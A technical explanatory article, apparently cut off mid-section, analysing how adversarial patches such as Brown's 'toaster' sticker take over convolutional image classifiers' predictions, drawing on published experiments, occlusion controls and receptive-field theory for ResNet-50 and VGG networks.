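# How a small image region comes to dominate a convolutional classifier's prediction

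## Universal patches and the classifiers they fool

An adversarial patch is a small image fragment, often a printed sticker, that makes an image classifier choose the wrong class for a picture containing it. An image classifier assigns a probability to each class in a fixed list and picks one class for the picture. Brown, Mané and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of a patch in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a widely used network at the time, classified the photograph as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and photographed it again, VGG16 classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

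A person looking at the second photograph still sees the banana in full view, along with a notebook and an odd sticker. Yet one small region determined the classifier's prediction for the whole image, despite plain evidence elsewhere in the frame. Explaining how that can happen requires some knowledge of what a convolutional network computes.

### From pixels to a class

Most of the networks that researchers have attacked with patches, including VGG16, were trained on ImageNet. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), a paper on generating patches, gives these figures for its own tests. Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows other things.

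ResNet-50 is a convenient example because many studies of patches include it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the family of residual networks to which it belongs. Its input is usually a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

The basic operation of a convolutional classifier is the convolution. The network slides a filter, which is a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, a filter for circles finds circles wherever they occur, an example used in *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). This helps the network recognise objects, but it also helps anyone making a patch,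 because a pattern that activates a filter in one corner of the image will activate it in another.

ResNet-50 has 64 filters in its first layer, so that layer produces 64 numbers for each location. Those numbers form the location's feature vector, and the grid of vectors is the feature map. Later layers run their filters over the previous feature map instead of pixels, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns. The grid gets coarser through the network, and the vectors get longer. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) reports that the grid shrinks from 112 by 112 locations to 7 by 7, and the layer table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) shows 2,048 numbers at each location of the last map. The last map therefore has 49 feature vectors for the entire photograph. Each one corresponds to a block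 of 32 by 32 pixels but responds to a wider area.

The network then averages the 49 vectors into a single vector $v$, a step known as global average pooling. A final linear layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for every class $k$, and computes the raw score of the class, its logit:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot v + b_k$$

Softmax turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

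Softmax probabilities must add up to one, so the probability of "toaster" can rise only if those of other classes fall. If the logit for "toaster" rose far enough, the probability of "banana" would collapse even if its own logit, and the evidence for a banana, stayed the same. Only differences between logits matter, since the ratio of two probabilities is $e^{z_a - z_b}$. In the first photograph "toaster" had at most 3%, so "banana" led it by at least ln(97/3), about 3.5. In the second "banana" had at most 1%, so "toaster" led by at least ln 99, about 4.6. The sticker therefore shifted the gap between them by at least about 8. That is a large shift, but 99% confidence is less imposing than it sounds, because a lead of a few units produces it.

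VGG16 follows the same plan up to its last feature map, but then it has large fully connected layers and no averaging step, so averaging can't explain any effect patches have on it.

### What makes a patch universal

A universal adversarial patch is a fixed image fragment optimised to make a classifier report a chosen class in almost any scene and at almost any position. Brown and colleagues maximised the log probability of the target class, averaged over many training photographs and over different positions, rotations and sizes of the patch. A pattern that works only on a white tablecloth, or only in the upper left corner, scores poorly on this average, so a high-scoring patch has to work more or less regardless of its surroundings. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the scene, the lighting or the camera angle in advance.

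Patches differ from the adversarial examples that most researchers studied before 2017, which were faint perturbations that changed every pixel of an image by too little for a person to notice. A patch leaves most of the image alone and replaces the rest outright, with no limit on how far the new pixels may depart from the old ones. Faint universal perturbations already existed, but they also changed the whole image. This difference is essential to explaining how one region comes to dominate, because a faint perturbation acts on all 49 locations of the final map at once, whereas a patch has to start from a few.

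Some patches are image-specific and behave very differently from universal ones. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet network, with a 42×42-pixel square in a 299×299 image, about 2% of the area. They placed the square near a corner so that it would be unlikely to cover the main object, and optimised a separate square for each combination of photograph, position and target class. The network ranked the target class first in 91% of attempts and gave it at least 90% confidence in 79% (the paper reports the number of attempts as both 100 and 110). The squares' pixel values could fall outside the range of any real image, which made the attack easier. When they shifted a square by a single pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. Moving a square to another photograph also failed unless they included a border from the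 source image.

Averaging over many photographs and positions removes much of that fragility. In the second half of the same study, Karmon and colleagues drew both at random during the optimisation, much as Brown's group had done, and obtained universal patches for 14 target classes. For one set of patches, they kept the pixel values within the valid range and placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs that had not been used to make it. The classifier ranked the target class first in 74.1% of these attempts, but with at least 90% confidence in only 28.3%.

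The result also depended heavily on which classes were involved. On photographs of bananas, the baseball patch succeeded 98% of the time and the volcano patch 6%. Photographs of academic gowns resisted nearly every patch. Karmon and colleagues conjecture that a class with local structure, such as a baseball, makes an easier target than a class that depends on the overall shape of the scene, such as a volcano. Testing 14 targets out of 1,000 classes is too few to confirm this, but it is consistent with how little of a scene fits in a small square.

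### The real toaster as a control

Brown and colleagues ran their digital tests on five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. In the single-model condition, they optimised a patch against one network and tested it on the same one. In the ensemble condition, they optimised a single patch against all five and averaged its success across them. They also optimised a patch against four networks and tested it on the fifth, to imitate an attacker who has no access to the target. Each point on their curves comes from 400 randomly chosen test images with the patch placed at random in each, and they repeated the test independently for every patch size. With 400 images, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to compare conditions that differ widely.

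Brown's group published the success rates as plots, without a table. Karmon and colleagues estimate that when the attacker knows the network, the patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases. They give about 35% for a disguised patch, such as the ones Brown's group made to look like a tie-dye peace sign. Universal patches need much more area than the image-specific squares because they have to work on any image.

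The control condition is the most informative about the mechanism. Brown and colleagues also inserted a picture of a real toaster into the test images, and it fared much worse than the optimised patches. They call its performance "relatively poor" and give no figure in the text. This suggests that a toaster patch is not just a very good picture of a toaster, although Karmon and colleagues remark that Brown's patches resemble their target class to some extent. The networks mostly did not switch to "toaster" when shown the real one, which is the desired behaviour, since "dog" is still the better answer for a photograph of a dog with a small toaster pasted into a corner.

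The patch outperformed the picture of a real toaster, so its optimised pixels must raise the "toaster" score more, for a given area, than a toaster's ordinary appearance does. However, the control used only one picture for one class, and another toaster, seen from a more typical angle, might have done better. The comparison also can't show whether the patch exaggerates the features of toasters or uses patterns that have little to do with toasters as people know them.

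The patch was weaker outside the networks Brown's group made it for. They tried the printed version on Demitasse, a third-party image recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

### How vulnerable standard classifiers remain

Standard ImageNet classifiers without special protection are still vulnerable eight or nine years after those experiments. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy under Brown's attack before applying their own defence. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 79.45% to 3.0%, and that of VGG-19 from 75.4% to 0.45%. A vision transformer, which relates parts of the image to one another through attention instead of a stack of convolutions, fell from 83.85% to 0.0%. The paper does not state the area of the patch or the number of test images, and people who present a defence have a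 reason to choose a strong attack, so the figures are better evidence that near-total failure is possible than that it is typical.

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) used Brown's attack as a baseline for their own method, with "toaster" as the target and a patch covering 14% of the image. They tested it on 1,000 photographs, one from each class, that the network had classified correctly. With the patch added, ResNet-50 classified 99.1% of them as "toaster", and VGG16 all of them. The paper doesn't specify whether one patch was used for every photograph or a new one was optimised for each. If each photograph had its own patch, the result is weaker evidence about universal patches than it appears.

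Ready-made patches do far less damage to networks they were not made for. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) released a collection of patches optimised to transfer between networks, so that others could run a quick, approximate test of robustness. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested ten of these on 5,000 images. The accuracy of ResNet-18, one of three networks used to make the patches, fell from 76.08% to 29.78%, and the attack produced the target class in 46.11% of cases. ResNet-50, which was not used to make them, fell from 82.70% to 60.85%, and the target class appeared in only 7.04% of cases. A vision transformer fell only slightly, from 85.10% to 82.68%. Such a result is weak evidence of robustness, because a network can resist patches made for other networks and still fail completely against one made for it, as the 0.0% measured by Chattopadhyay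 and colleagues shows.

A patch's effect also depends on where it is placed. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) pasted a ready-made patch of 50 by 50 pixels, just under 5% of the image, at random positions, and ResNet-50 misclassified 39% of the images it had previously classified correctly. For 84% of images, the patch caused an error in at least one position. But they counted any wrong class as an error and reported no comparison with a blank square, so some of these errors may come from the patch simply covering the object. Searching more than ten thousand positions, they found an error for 69% of images even with a square of 10 by 10 pixels, which is 0.2% of the area (the paper's "2 %" is a slip). An error at the worst of those positions is a sign of fragility, but it is much weaker evidence of one region taking over the prediction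 than Brown's tabletop test, where the banana stayed visible and the network named the class the sticker was made for.

That stronger effect is the one that needs explaining. A patch 50 pixels across overlaps at most nine of the 49 locations in ResNet-50's final grid. Its influence may spread to the other locations as it passes through the layers, or the patch may be able to change the prediction without them. If it can, we need to know how large the values at those few locations must become to outweigh some forty others in an average. Looking inside the network would help, but a heat map of the evidence for "toaster" may not point at the sticker. Perhaps the cause lies in training. Brown and colleagues suspected that a network trained with one label per image learns to detect only the most salient item in the frame. If so, a different kind of training should change the outcome.

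## What it means for one region to dominate a prediction

The claim that a small region dominates a prediction can mean four different things, and an experiment that establishes one may not establish the others.

A region dominates a prediction causally if replacing only that region's pixels changes the predicted class. It dominates independently of context if the same content produces the same class in different scenes. An experimenter can test this by pasting the content into many photographs that weren't used to create it and counting how often the classifier predicts that class. A region is sufficient if it produces the class alone on a blank background. It dominates arithmetically if it contributes most of the predicted class's logit, which can be measured only with some method of dividing the logit among locations.

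A region can easily dominate a prediction in the arithmetical sense but not the causal sense, or the reverse. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the logit for "dog" is 12, the runner-up has 2, and the dog's head supplies 9 of the 12. The head dominates arithmetically, but if it is blanked out and nothing else changes, "dog" still wins by 3 to 2. Now suppose that "dog" leads "toaster" by 10 to 9.5, and a small mark adds 1 to "toaster". The mark changes the class, although it supplies less than a tenth of the winning logit.

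The causal and sufficiency tests can also give different results in real cases. Brown and colleagues cite an attack by Su and colleagues that changed one pixel in images of 32 by 32 pixels and fooled the network on most of them. Those pixels pass the causal test, but it would be very surprising if one of them were sufficient, since a lone pixel on a blank canvas contains almost nothing to classify. Brown's group also used a picture of a real toaster as a control. A network would likely recognise it on a blank background, but it did poorly at changing the prediction when added to other scenes.

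### Lost evidence and added evidence

A patch pasted over the main object can pass the causal test for a dull reason, which is that it hides the object. The control for this is a plain grey square of the same size in the same place. Let $m$ be the target class's logit minus the true class's logit. Then

$$m_{\text{patch}} - m_{\text{clean}} = (m_{\text{grey}} - m_{\text{clean}}) + (m_{\text{patch}} - m_{\text{grey}})$$

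The first bracket is the effect of losing whatever the square covers, and the second is the effect of the patch's content. How accurately this separates the two effects depends on how neutral the control is. A grey square isn't perfectly neutral, because it has edges and a colour of its own, but it contains no pattern optimised for the target.

Most studies report success rates instead of logits, and success rates need a more careful control. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which concerns vision-language models that locate people in images, counts an adversarial patch's successes only among images where the model still finds the person under a grey patch. Subtracting the grey patch's failure rate instead would understate the effect. If the grey patch causes errors on 40 of 100 images, and the adversarial patch causes errors on the same 40 and 30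 more, subtraction gives an effect of 30%. But only 60 images could have shown an added effect, so the adversarial patch's success rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

A random-noise control is less useful when the patch is large enough to hide much of the object. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) used this control to test adversarial patches on object detectors. It counted a result as valid only if the detector's confidence in the object was at least 0.3 higher with the noise than with the adversarial patch. At 16 by 16 centimetres, the plant and the bottle gave no valid result because the patch hid too much of them, whatever its content.

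For classifiers, the identity of the wrong class is often a better guide than the overall error rate to whether a patch has taken over the prediction or only hidden the object. Covering a banana could produce any of hundreds of wrong classes and has no reason to favour "toaster". Counting only the images assigned to the patch's target class therefore roughly controls for occlusion, while counting all errors doesn't. By that measure, most of the errors that Kumar and Agarwal's ready-made patches caused in ResNet-50 weren't takeovers, because the model rarely predicted the target class. Kimhi and colleagues counted all errors. When they moved their patch from random positions to the area that a segmentation network rated most likely to be an object, ResNet-50's error rate rose from 39% to 46%, but hiding more of the object could explain the whole increase.

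An adversarial patch's optimised content affects the prediction in addition to the effect of covering part of the scene. Pintor and colleagues compared many networks and found that accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy under random patches well, but predicted accuracy under adversarial patches less well. A more direct test is to damage the patch while it still covers the same part of the scene. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) did roughly this with Inception v3, using toaster and banana patches at 25% of the image. It masked the few pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, most of which lay inside the patch, and the label changed, though not necessarily back to the original. Masking a patch can't reveal the object underneath, so the change must come mainly from the loss of the patch's content.

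### Carrying the class into another scene

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg optimised squares for single photographs. These squares pass the causal test but fail the test of context-independence, because they generally stopped working in other photographs. Their pixels added evidence for the target only in combination with the surrounding pixels, so crediting the square alone is misleading.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) uses context-independence to detect patches. The system finds the regions that most influence a prediction, pastes each onto 100 other photographs and counts how many the classifier then assigns to the same class. It then pastes an inert pattern of the same shape, such as random noise, and records the classifier's confidence. An adversarial region should change most of the predictions, while the inert pattern should leave confidence high. A small ordinary region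 changes few predictions. A large one may change many because it hides the objects in the photographs, but the noise should then change many too, for the same reason.

Researchers pasted Brown's toaster patch at random positions on 400 ImageNet photographs, covering about 25% of each, and VGG16 misclassified 338 of them as intended. Their detection system flagged 333 of these and raised false alarms on just under 5% of unpatched photographs. These results support the idea that the patch's effect does not depend on the surrounding scene. To flag a photograph, the system had to cut a region out of it and show that the region still worked in other scenes. Ordinary regions rarely passed this test.

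Chou and colleagues also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch beside it. VGG16 classified all 610 frames without the patch correctly and failed on all 541 frames with it. The patch did not cover the banana, so occlusion explains little of the failure. Frames from one video of one banana count as far fewer than 541 independent trials, and the photographs are better evidence about varied scenes.

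### Ordinary photographs in which a few pixels suffice

Sufficiency is common even in photographs that no attacker has altered. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for small sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence in its prediction above a threshold when all the other pixels are replaced with the average colour. On ImageNet, they used gradients to choose which pixels to remove, 100 at a time. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of an image to reach 90% confidence. The average for a class ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Many of the remaining pixels lay near the border and away from the object. In a photograph of a pizza, the remaining pixels followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it.

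Carter's group also kept a fixed share of pixels in every image and measured accuracy without retraining. Their other dataset, CIFAR-10, has small images in ten classes.

| Network and dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, full images | Accuracy, selected pixels | Accuracy, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 10% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 0.75% |
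| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10% | 76.1% | 45.1% | 0.28% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | 76.1% | 68.4% | 0.67% |

How much accuracy a network loses when most pixels are removed varies a great deal. With 10% of the pixels left, Inception v3 loses little accuracy, whereas ResNet-50 loses 31 percentage points. People do far worse than the networks on such images. Four participants averaged 19.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the pixels left, where guessing would give 10%.

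These results need some care. Each remaining pixel has its original colour, but the search chose the pixels using the network's own response, so the pattern of gaps is itself a product of optimisation. The subsets also transferred poorly between networks: one ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while another copy, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. The pixels are also scattered, so they don't form a single region like a patch.

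Even so, Carter and colleagues show why sufficiency is weak evidence of dominance. A region that is sufficient on a blank canvas may not determine the prediction when another object is present. Sufficiency doesn't imply causation either. Their method can find several separate sufficient subsets in one photograph, and it keeps searching only while the network's confidence stays high with the earlier subsets masked. When the search continues after a subset is masked, the network can still make the same prediction without that subset.

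### Universal perturbations as dominant features

A perturbation spread over the whole image occupies no region, so the question becomes which of two overlaid inputs dominates. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, proposed a measure. They add two inputs $a$ and $b$ pixel by pixel to get $c$, then run the network on all three and record every class's logit, which gives the vectors $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. For each of the two inputs, they compute the Pearson correlation with the result:

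$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of logits have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The input with the higher correlation counts as dominant.

To check the measure, they added 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and ran VGG19 on the sums. In 445 pairs, the network assigned the sum the same class as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of those pairs. The average correlations were 0.74 for the dominant photograph and 0.27 for the other. In the remaining 555 pairs, the network chose a third class, and the averages were closer, at 0.63 and 0.33.

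Zhang and colleagues then added a universal perturbation for "sea lion" to a photograph, changing no pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255. A person would still see little but the photograph, yet the combined image's logits correlated strongly with those of the perturbation and hardly at all with those of the photograph. When they added moderate random noise instead, the correlation with the photograph's logits was still 0.91. They concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images act like noise when combined with them. Perturbations made for a single image showed the opposite pattern. Their logits correlated weakly with those of the combined image, and they seemed to form features only together with the image they were made for, much like Karmon's squares.

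If images act only as noise to the perturbation, the choice of images for the optimisation shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues found that photographs from three unrelated datasets worked almost as well as ImageNet's training set, but white images and random noise worked less well, which counts against a literal reading of the claim. Perhaps a perturbation becomes robust only if it is optimised against the competing features of natural photographs. The dominance was also incomplete, since the "sea lion" perturbations succeeded on about 72% of images for VGG19. It was specific to the network too. A perturbation made for ResNet-152 produced "sea lion" on 70% of images with that network and on fewer than 2% with each of four others.

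### From whole-image perturbations to patches

Zhang and colleagues tested no patches, but their measure carries over neatly. Let $x$ be the photograph, $p$ the patch on a canvas of the same size, and $M$ a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The patched image is

$$c = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. So the patched image is also a sum of two inputs, a photograph with a blank hole and a patch on a blank canvas. If zero stands for the average colour, as it does after the usual normalisation, the photograph with the hole is the grey-square control and the patch on its canvas is the sufficiency test. Running the network on those two inputs and on the patched image would give both correlations.

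The explanation is harder to apply to a patch. A whole-image perturbation alters the banana's own pixels, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it corrupts the image's features until the network can't recognise them. A patch beside the banana leaves those pixels unchanged, so it must either disturb the banana's features as its influence spreads through the layers, or leave them intact and outweigh them. In the second case, the original photograph's logits might still correlate noticeably with those of the patched image, even though "toaster" ranks first.

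Some evidence suggests that universal perturbations behave like patches in other respects. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) made perturbations for ten broad ImageNet classes on ResNet-18. They cut out 64 random pieces of 80 by 80 pixels and tested each alone. The most effective pieces looked most like the target class to a person. For one of the two types of perturbation, they amplified the weaker pieces to equal strength, so those results don't show how effective the pieces were at their original strength. They also shifted whole perturbations sideways and vertically. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect, while the success rate of those made for single images fell to 10%, the level of chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels. Optimising over many photographs thus seems to favour compact patterns that tolerate movement,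 even when the optimiser can change every pixel.

Patches and faint noise may still act on different features. *Carpet-bombing patch* (2022) found that patches changed a network's internal features more than faint noise did, concentrated the change on fewer features, and by default attacked different ones. The larger, more concentrated changes fit the idea of dominant features. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, attributed the success of universal perturbations to networks' high sensitivity to fine detail. That explanation may not apply to patches, which can use bold shapes and full contrast.

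### What has to be shown for universal patches

A universal patch must dominate in the causal sense to be effective and in the context-independent sense to be universal. Experiments must also distinguish the evidence the patch adds from the evidence it covers up, either by comparing it with a plain square or by counting only predictions of the target class. The results from Brown's and Chou's groups meet these requirements reasonably well for large patches when the attacker knows the network. The evidence is much weaker for small patches and for networks the patch wasn't made for.

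Sufficiency is neither necessary for dominance nor enough to establish it. A patch could fail on an unnatural blank canvas and still dominate the prediction in every real scene, while Carter's pixels pass the test without dominating anything. The test is still useful because a patch that produces "toaster" on a blank canvas doesn't depend on the scene.

Arithmetical dominance may explain the takeover, but it is not part of the takeover's definition. If the locations under the patch supply most of the "toaster" logit, large values at those few locations may be enough to explain the result. If they supply little of it, the patch must be changing features elsewhere in the map, and how much it can change them depends on how far its influence spreads through the layers.

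## How far a patch reaches through the layers of the network

A patch that covers 3% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph is a square about 39 pixels wide, with the area of about one and a half of the 49 locations in ResNet-50's final feature map. The patch can still alter features far from where it lies, because a convolution wider than one location mixes neighbouring features, and ResNet-50 applies seventeen of these in sequence. Without this mixing, nearly all of the map would hold the same evidence for a banana as it did before the patch was added.

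### Which pixels can affect a feature

The theoretical receptive field of a feature is the set of all input pixels that can affect it at all. After one layer with a 3×3 kernel, a feature depends on three pixels along each axis. A second such layer combines three neighbouring features, so its output depends on five pixels, and a third layer makes it seven. The field grows faster once a layer has a stride of 2, which means that its filter moves two steps at a time and halves the grid. Every step in the later layers then covers twice as many pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the field along one axis as

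$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the kernel width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Each layer adds its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it.

ResNet-50 starts with a 7×7 convolution, which makes the receptive field 7 pixels wide. This layer has a stride of 2, so the 3×3 max-pooling layer after it adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a total of 11. Pooling also has a stride of 2, so neighbouring locations are now 4 pixels apart. The network then has 16 residual blocks, in stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. Each block has one 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, which don't widen the field. The three blocks of the first stage add 2 × 4 = 8 pixels each, which brings the field to 35. Each block also has a skip connection that bypasses its convolutions, but the widest route determines the size of the theoretical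 field.

From the second stage on, each stage halves the grid once, with a stride of 2 in either its first 1×1 convolution or its first 3×3 convolution. The size of the receptive field depends on which one the implementation uses. If the stride is in the 3×3 convolution, that layer still works at the finer spacing and so adds only half as much to the receptive field.

| Output of | Grid | Pixels between neighbours | Field, stride in 1×1 | Field, stride in 3×3 | Share of grid within reach of a central 39-pixel patch |
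|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 56×56 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 5% |
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 4 | 35 | 35 | 12% |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 8 | 99 | 91 | 37% |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 16 | 291 | 267 | 100% |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 32 | 483 | 427 | 100% |

The last column describes the same connections from the patch's side. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the term "projective field" for the later features that a given input location can affect. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), a paper on defending classifiers against patches, gives a formula for its size. A patch $p$ pixels wide can affect at most $\lceil (p + r - 1)/s \rceil$ locations along each axis, where $s$ is the number of pixels between neighbouring locations. The column applies this formula to the version with the stride in the 3×3 layer. Most of the spread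 happens in the third stage, since the patch can affect at most 37% of the grid before that stage and all of it afterwards.

The two versions also explain why published figures disagree. Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, using a TensorFlow implementation, while the version in torchvision, a widely used PyTorch library, has a field of 427. Xiang and colleagues quote 483 although they used torchvision's weights. The error hardly matters, because both fields are much wider than the photograph. A field of 427 pixels extends 213 pixels to each side of its centre, and with the usual padding the centres lie every 32 pixels from 0 to 192. Every location therefore covers the entire photograph except those in the first row and column, which miss a ten-pixel strip at the far edge.

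### Why influence falls with distance

A pixel inside the theoretical field may have almost no effect on the feature. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, defined the effective receptive field as the part of the theoretical field whose pixels have a non-negligible effect. They measured this effect by the gradient $\partial y/\partial x$, which is how much the feature $y$ changes for a tiny change in the pixel $x$.

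The derivation begins with a simple network in which every layer has a stride of 1, all the weights are equal, and there is no nonlinearity. A pixel's influence on a feature is then proportional to the number of paths that connect them. With kernels three pixels wide, the numbers of paths along one axis are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 after two layers and 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 after three. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so after three layers the central pixel has 49 paths to the feature, while a pixel in the corner of the field has one.

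Dividing these counts by their total turns them into probabilities. They match the distribution of a sum of $n$ independent random steps, one for each layer, where each step is equally likely to land on any of the $k$ positions in the kernel. By the central limit theorem, such a sum approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve, as the number of steps grows. A single step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation is

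$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers with 3×3 kernels, the standard deviation is about 3.7 pixels, and the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. The central 15×15 square takes up 13% of that field's area but contains about 92% of the paths. The theoretical field's width grows in proportion to depth, while the effective field's width grows in proportion to the square root of depth. With 80 layers, the theoretical field would be almost four times as wide, at 161 pixels, but the standard deviation would only double.

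Luo and colleagues checked this prediction on artificial networks with 3×3 kernels. The width of the effective receptive field grew as depth to the power of 0.56, and its ratio to the width of the theoretical field shrank as depth to the power of −0.43. The theory predicts exponents of 0.5 and −0.5.

Real networks have both positive and negative weights, so the contributions of different paths can cancel. For random weights with a mean of zero, Luo and colleagues worked with the variance of the gradient, which follows the same recursion as the path counts and therefore has the same Gaussian profile. The typical size of the gradient is the square root of its variance, so its profile is wider by a factor of √2, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 pixels in the 20-layer example. This argument assumes that the weights are independent of the gradients and that their variance is the same in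 every layer, up to a constant. For networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, it also assumes that the values entering the function are symmetric around zero. Training can violate all of these assumptions. The gradient also describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, whereas a patch replaces pixels entirely.

Strides widen the profile quickly. In *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (2016), Luo and colleagues treat every layer after a stride of 2 as a layer whose kernel has gaps, so each of its steps is twice as long and has four times the variance. Adding up the variances along the route through every convolution in torchvision's ResNet-50 gives a standard deviation of about 51 pixels. The last two stages account for 93% of the variance but contain only nine 3×3 layers, and a sum of a few long steps approximates a Gaussian less closely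 than a sum of many short ones.

Skip connections make the profile narrower. A signal can pass through or around the convolutions in each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, so there are $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible routes. The most common routes pass through the convolutions of half the blocks. Luo and colleagues calculate that the field of such a route is $1/\sqrt{2}$ as wide as the widest one, which would reduce the 51 pixels to about 36.

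### Effective fields after training

Training enlarges the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label every part of a street scene. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, and its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across before training to almost 150 afterwards. They saw the same growth in a classifier for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10. That network's theoretical field was more than twice as wide as the image, but even after training its effective field did not fill it.

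For the networks that researchers usually attack with patches, the most useful measurements come from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*. They computed the gradient of the central location in the last feature map with respect to every pixel for torchvision's ImageNet models. They set negative gradients to zero, averaged the rest over a test set of bird photographs and fitted a Gaussian to the result.

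| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Standard deviation of effective field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 × 74 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 × 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 × 62 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60 × 61 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 61 × 59 |

Extra depth didn't widen the effective field among the three largest networks. ResNet-101 has 17 more blocks than ResNet-50, all in the third stage, and by the path count the standard deviation of its effective field should be about 45% larger. Kim and colleagues found that it was slightly smaller than ResNet-50's. They conclude that the effective field stops growing at a certain size, contrary to the square-root law. The law still explains why influence is greatest at the centre, but it poorly predicts the width of a trained residual network's field.

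ResNet-50's effective field is larger than the phrase "small central part" suggests. Its standard deviation is about 64 pixels, so a pixel 32 pixels from the centre still has 88% of the central pixel's influence. The figure falls to 60% at 64 pixels, 32% at 96 and about 1% at 192. In their artificial networks, Luo and colleagues counted a pixel as part of the effective field if its gradient was above 4.55% of the central one. By that standard, ResNet-50's effective field would be about 315 pixels across, which is small compared with the theoretical field but not with the photograph.

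VGG-16's field is much narrower. In an earlier paper, *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020), Kim, Koo and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 32 by 33 pixels for its last feature map, with an almost perfect Gaussian fit. Each of the map's 14 by 14 locations has a theoretical field 196 pixels wide.

*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026), a paper on object detection, reports the size of the effective field at each stage of ResNet-50. Averaged over 5,000 photographs, the field's standard deviation grew by a factor of about 2.29 from one stage to the next. The distance between neighbouring locations doubles at each stage, so the field grew by only about 15% per stage when measured in grid steps. A patch therefore influences a similar number of locations at each stage, and these make up a growing share of the map mainly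 because the map has fewer locations.

Kim and colleagues also found a fine checkerboard inside these smooth profiles, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply in influence. They trace it to layers that combine an odd kernel width with a stride of 2, because successive placements of the kernel overlap on some pixels and not on others. This may help explain why Karmon's image-specific squares stopped working when shifted by a single pixel, since the shift moves each patch pixel from a strong position to a weak one or the reverse. A universal patch has to work at both kinds of position. No one appears to have tested this explanation, and Karmon's group used Inception v3, which Kim's group didn't measure.

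### How many local predictions a patch changes

Effective fields describe sensitivity to small changes. To find out how an actual patch changes the final map, Xiang and colleagues applied ResNet-50's final classification layer separately to the feature vector at each location. This gives each location its own class scores, called local logits, and the class with the highest score is the local prediction. They compared the local predictions with the photograph's true class before and after adding a patch that covered 3% of the pixels, using 5,000 random ImageNet photographs, ImageNette (a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes) and CIFAR-10.

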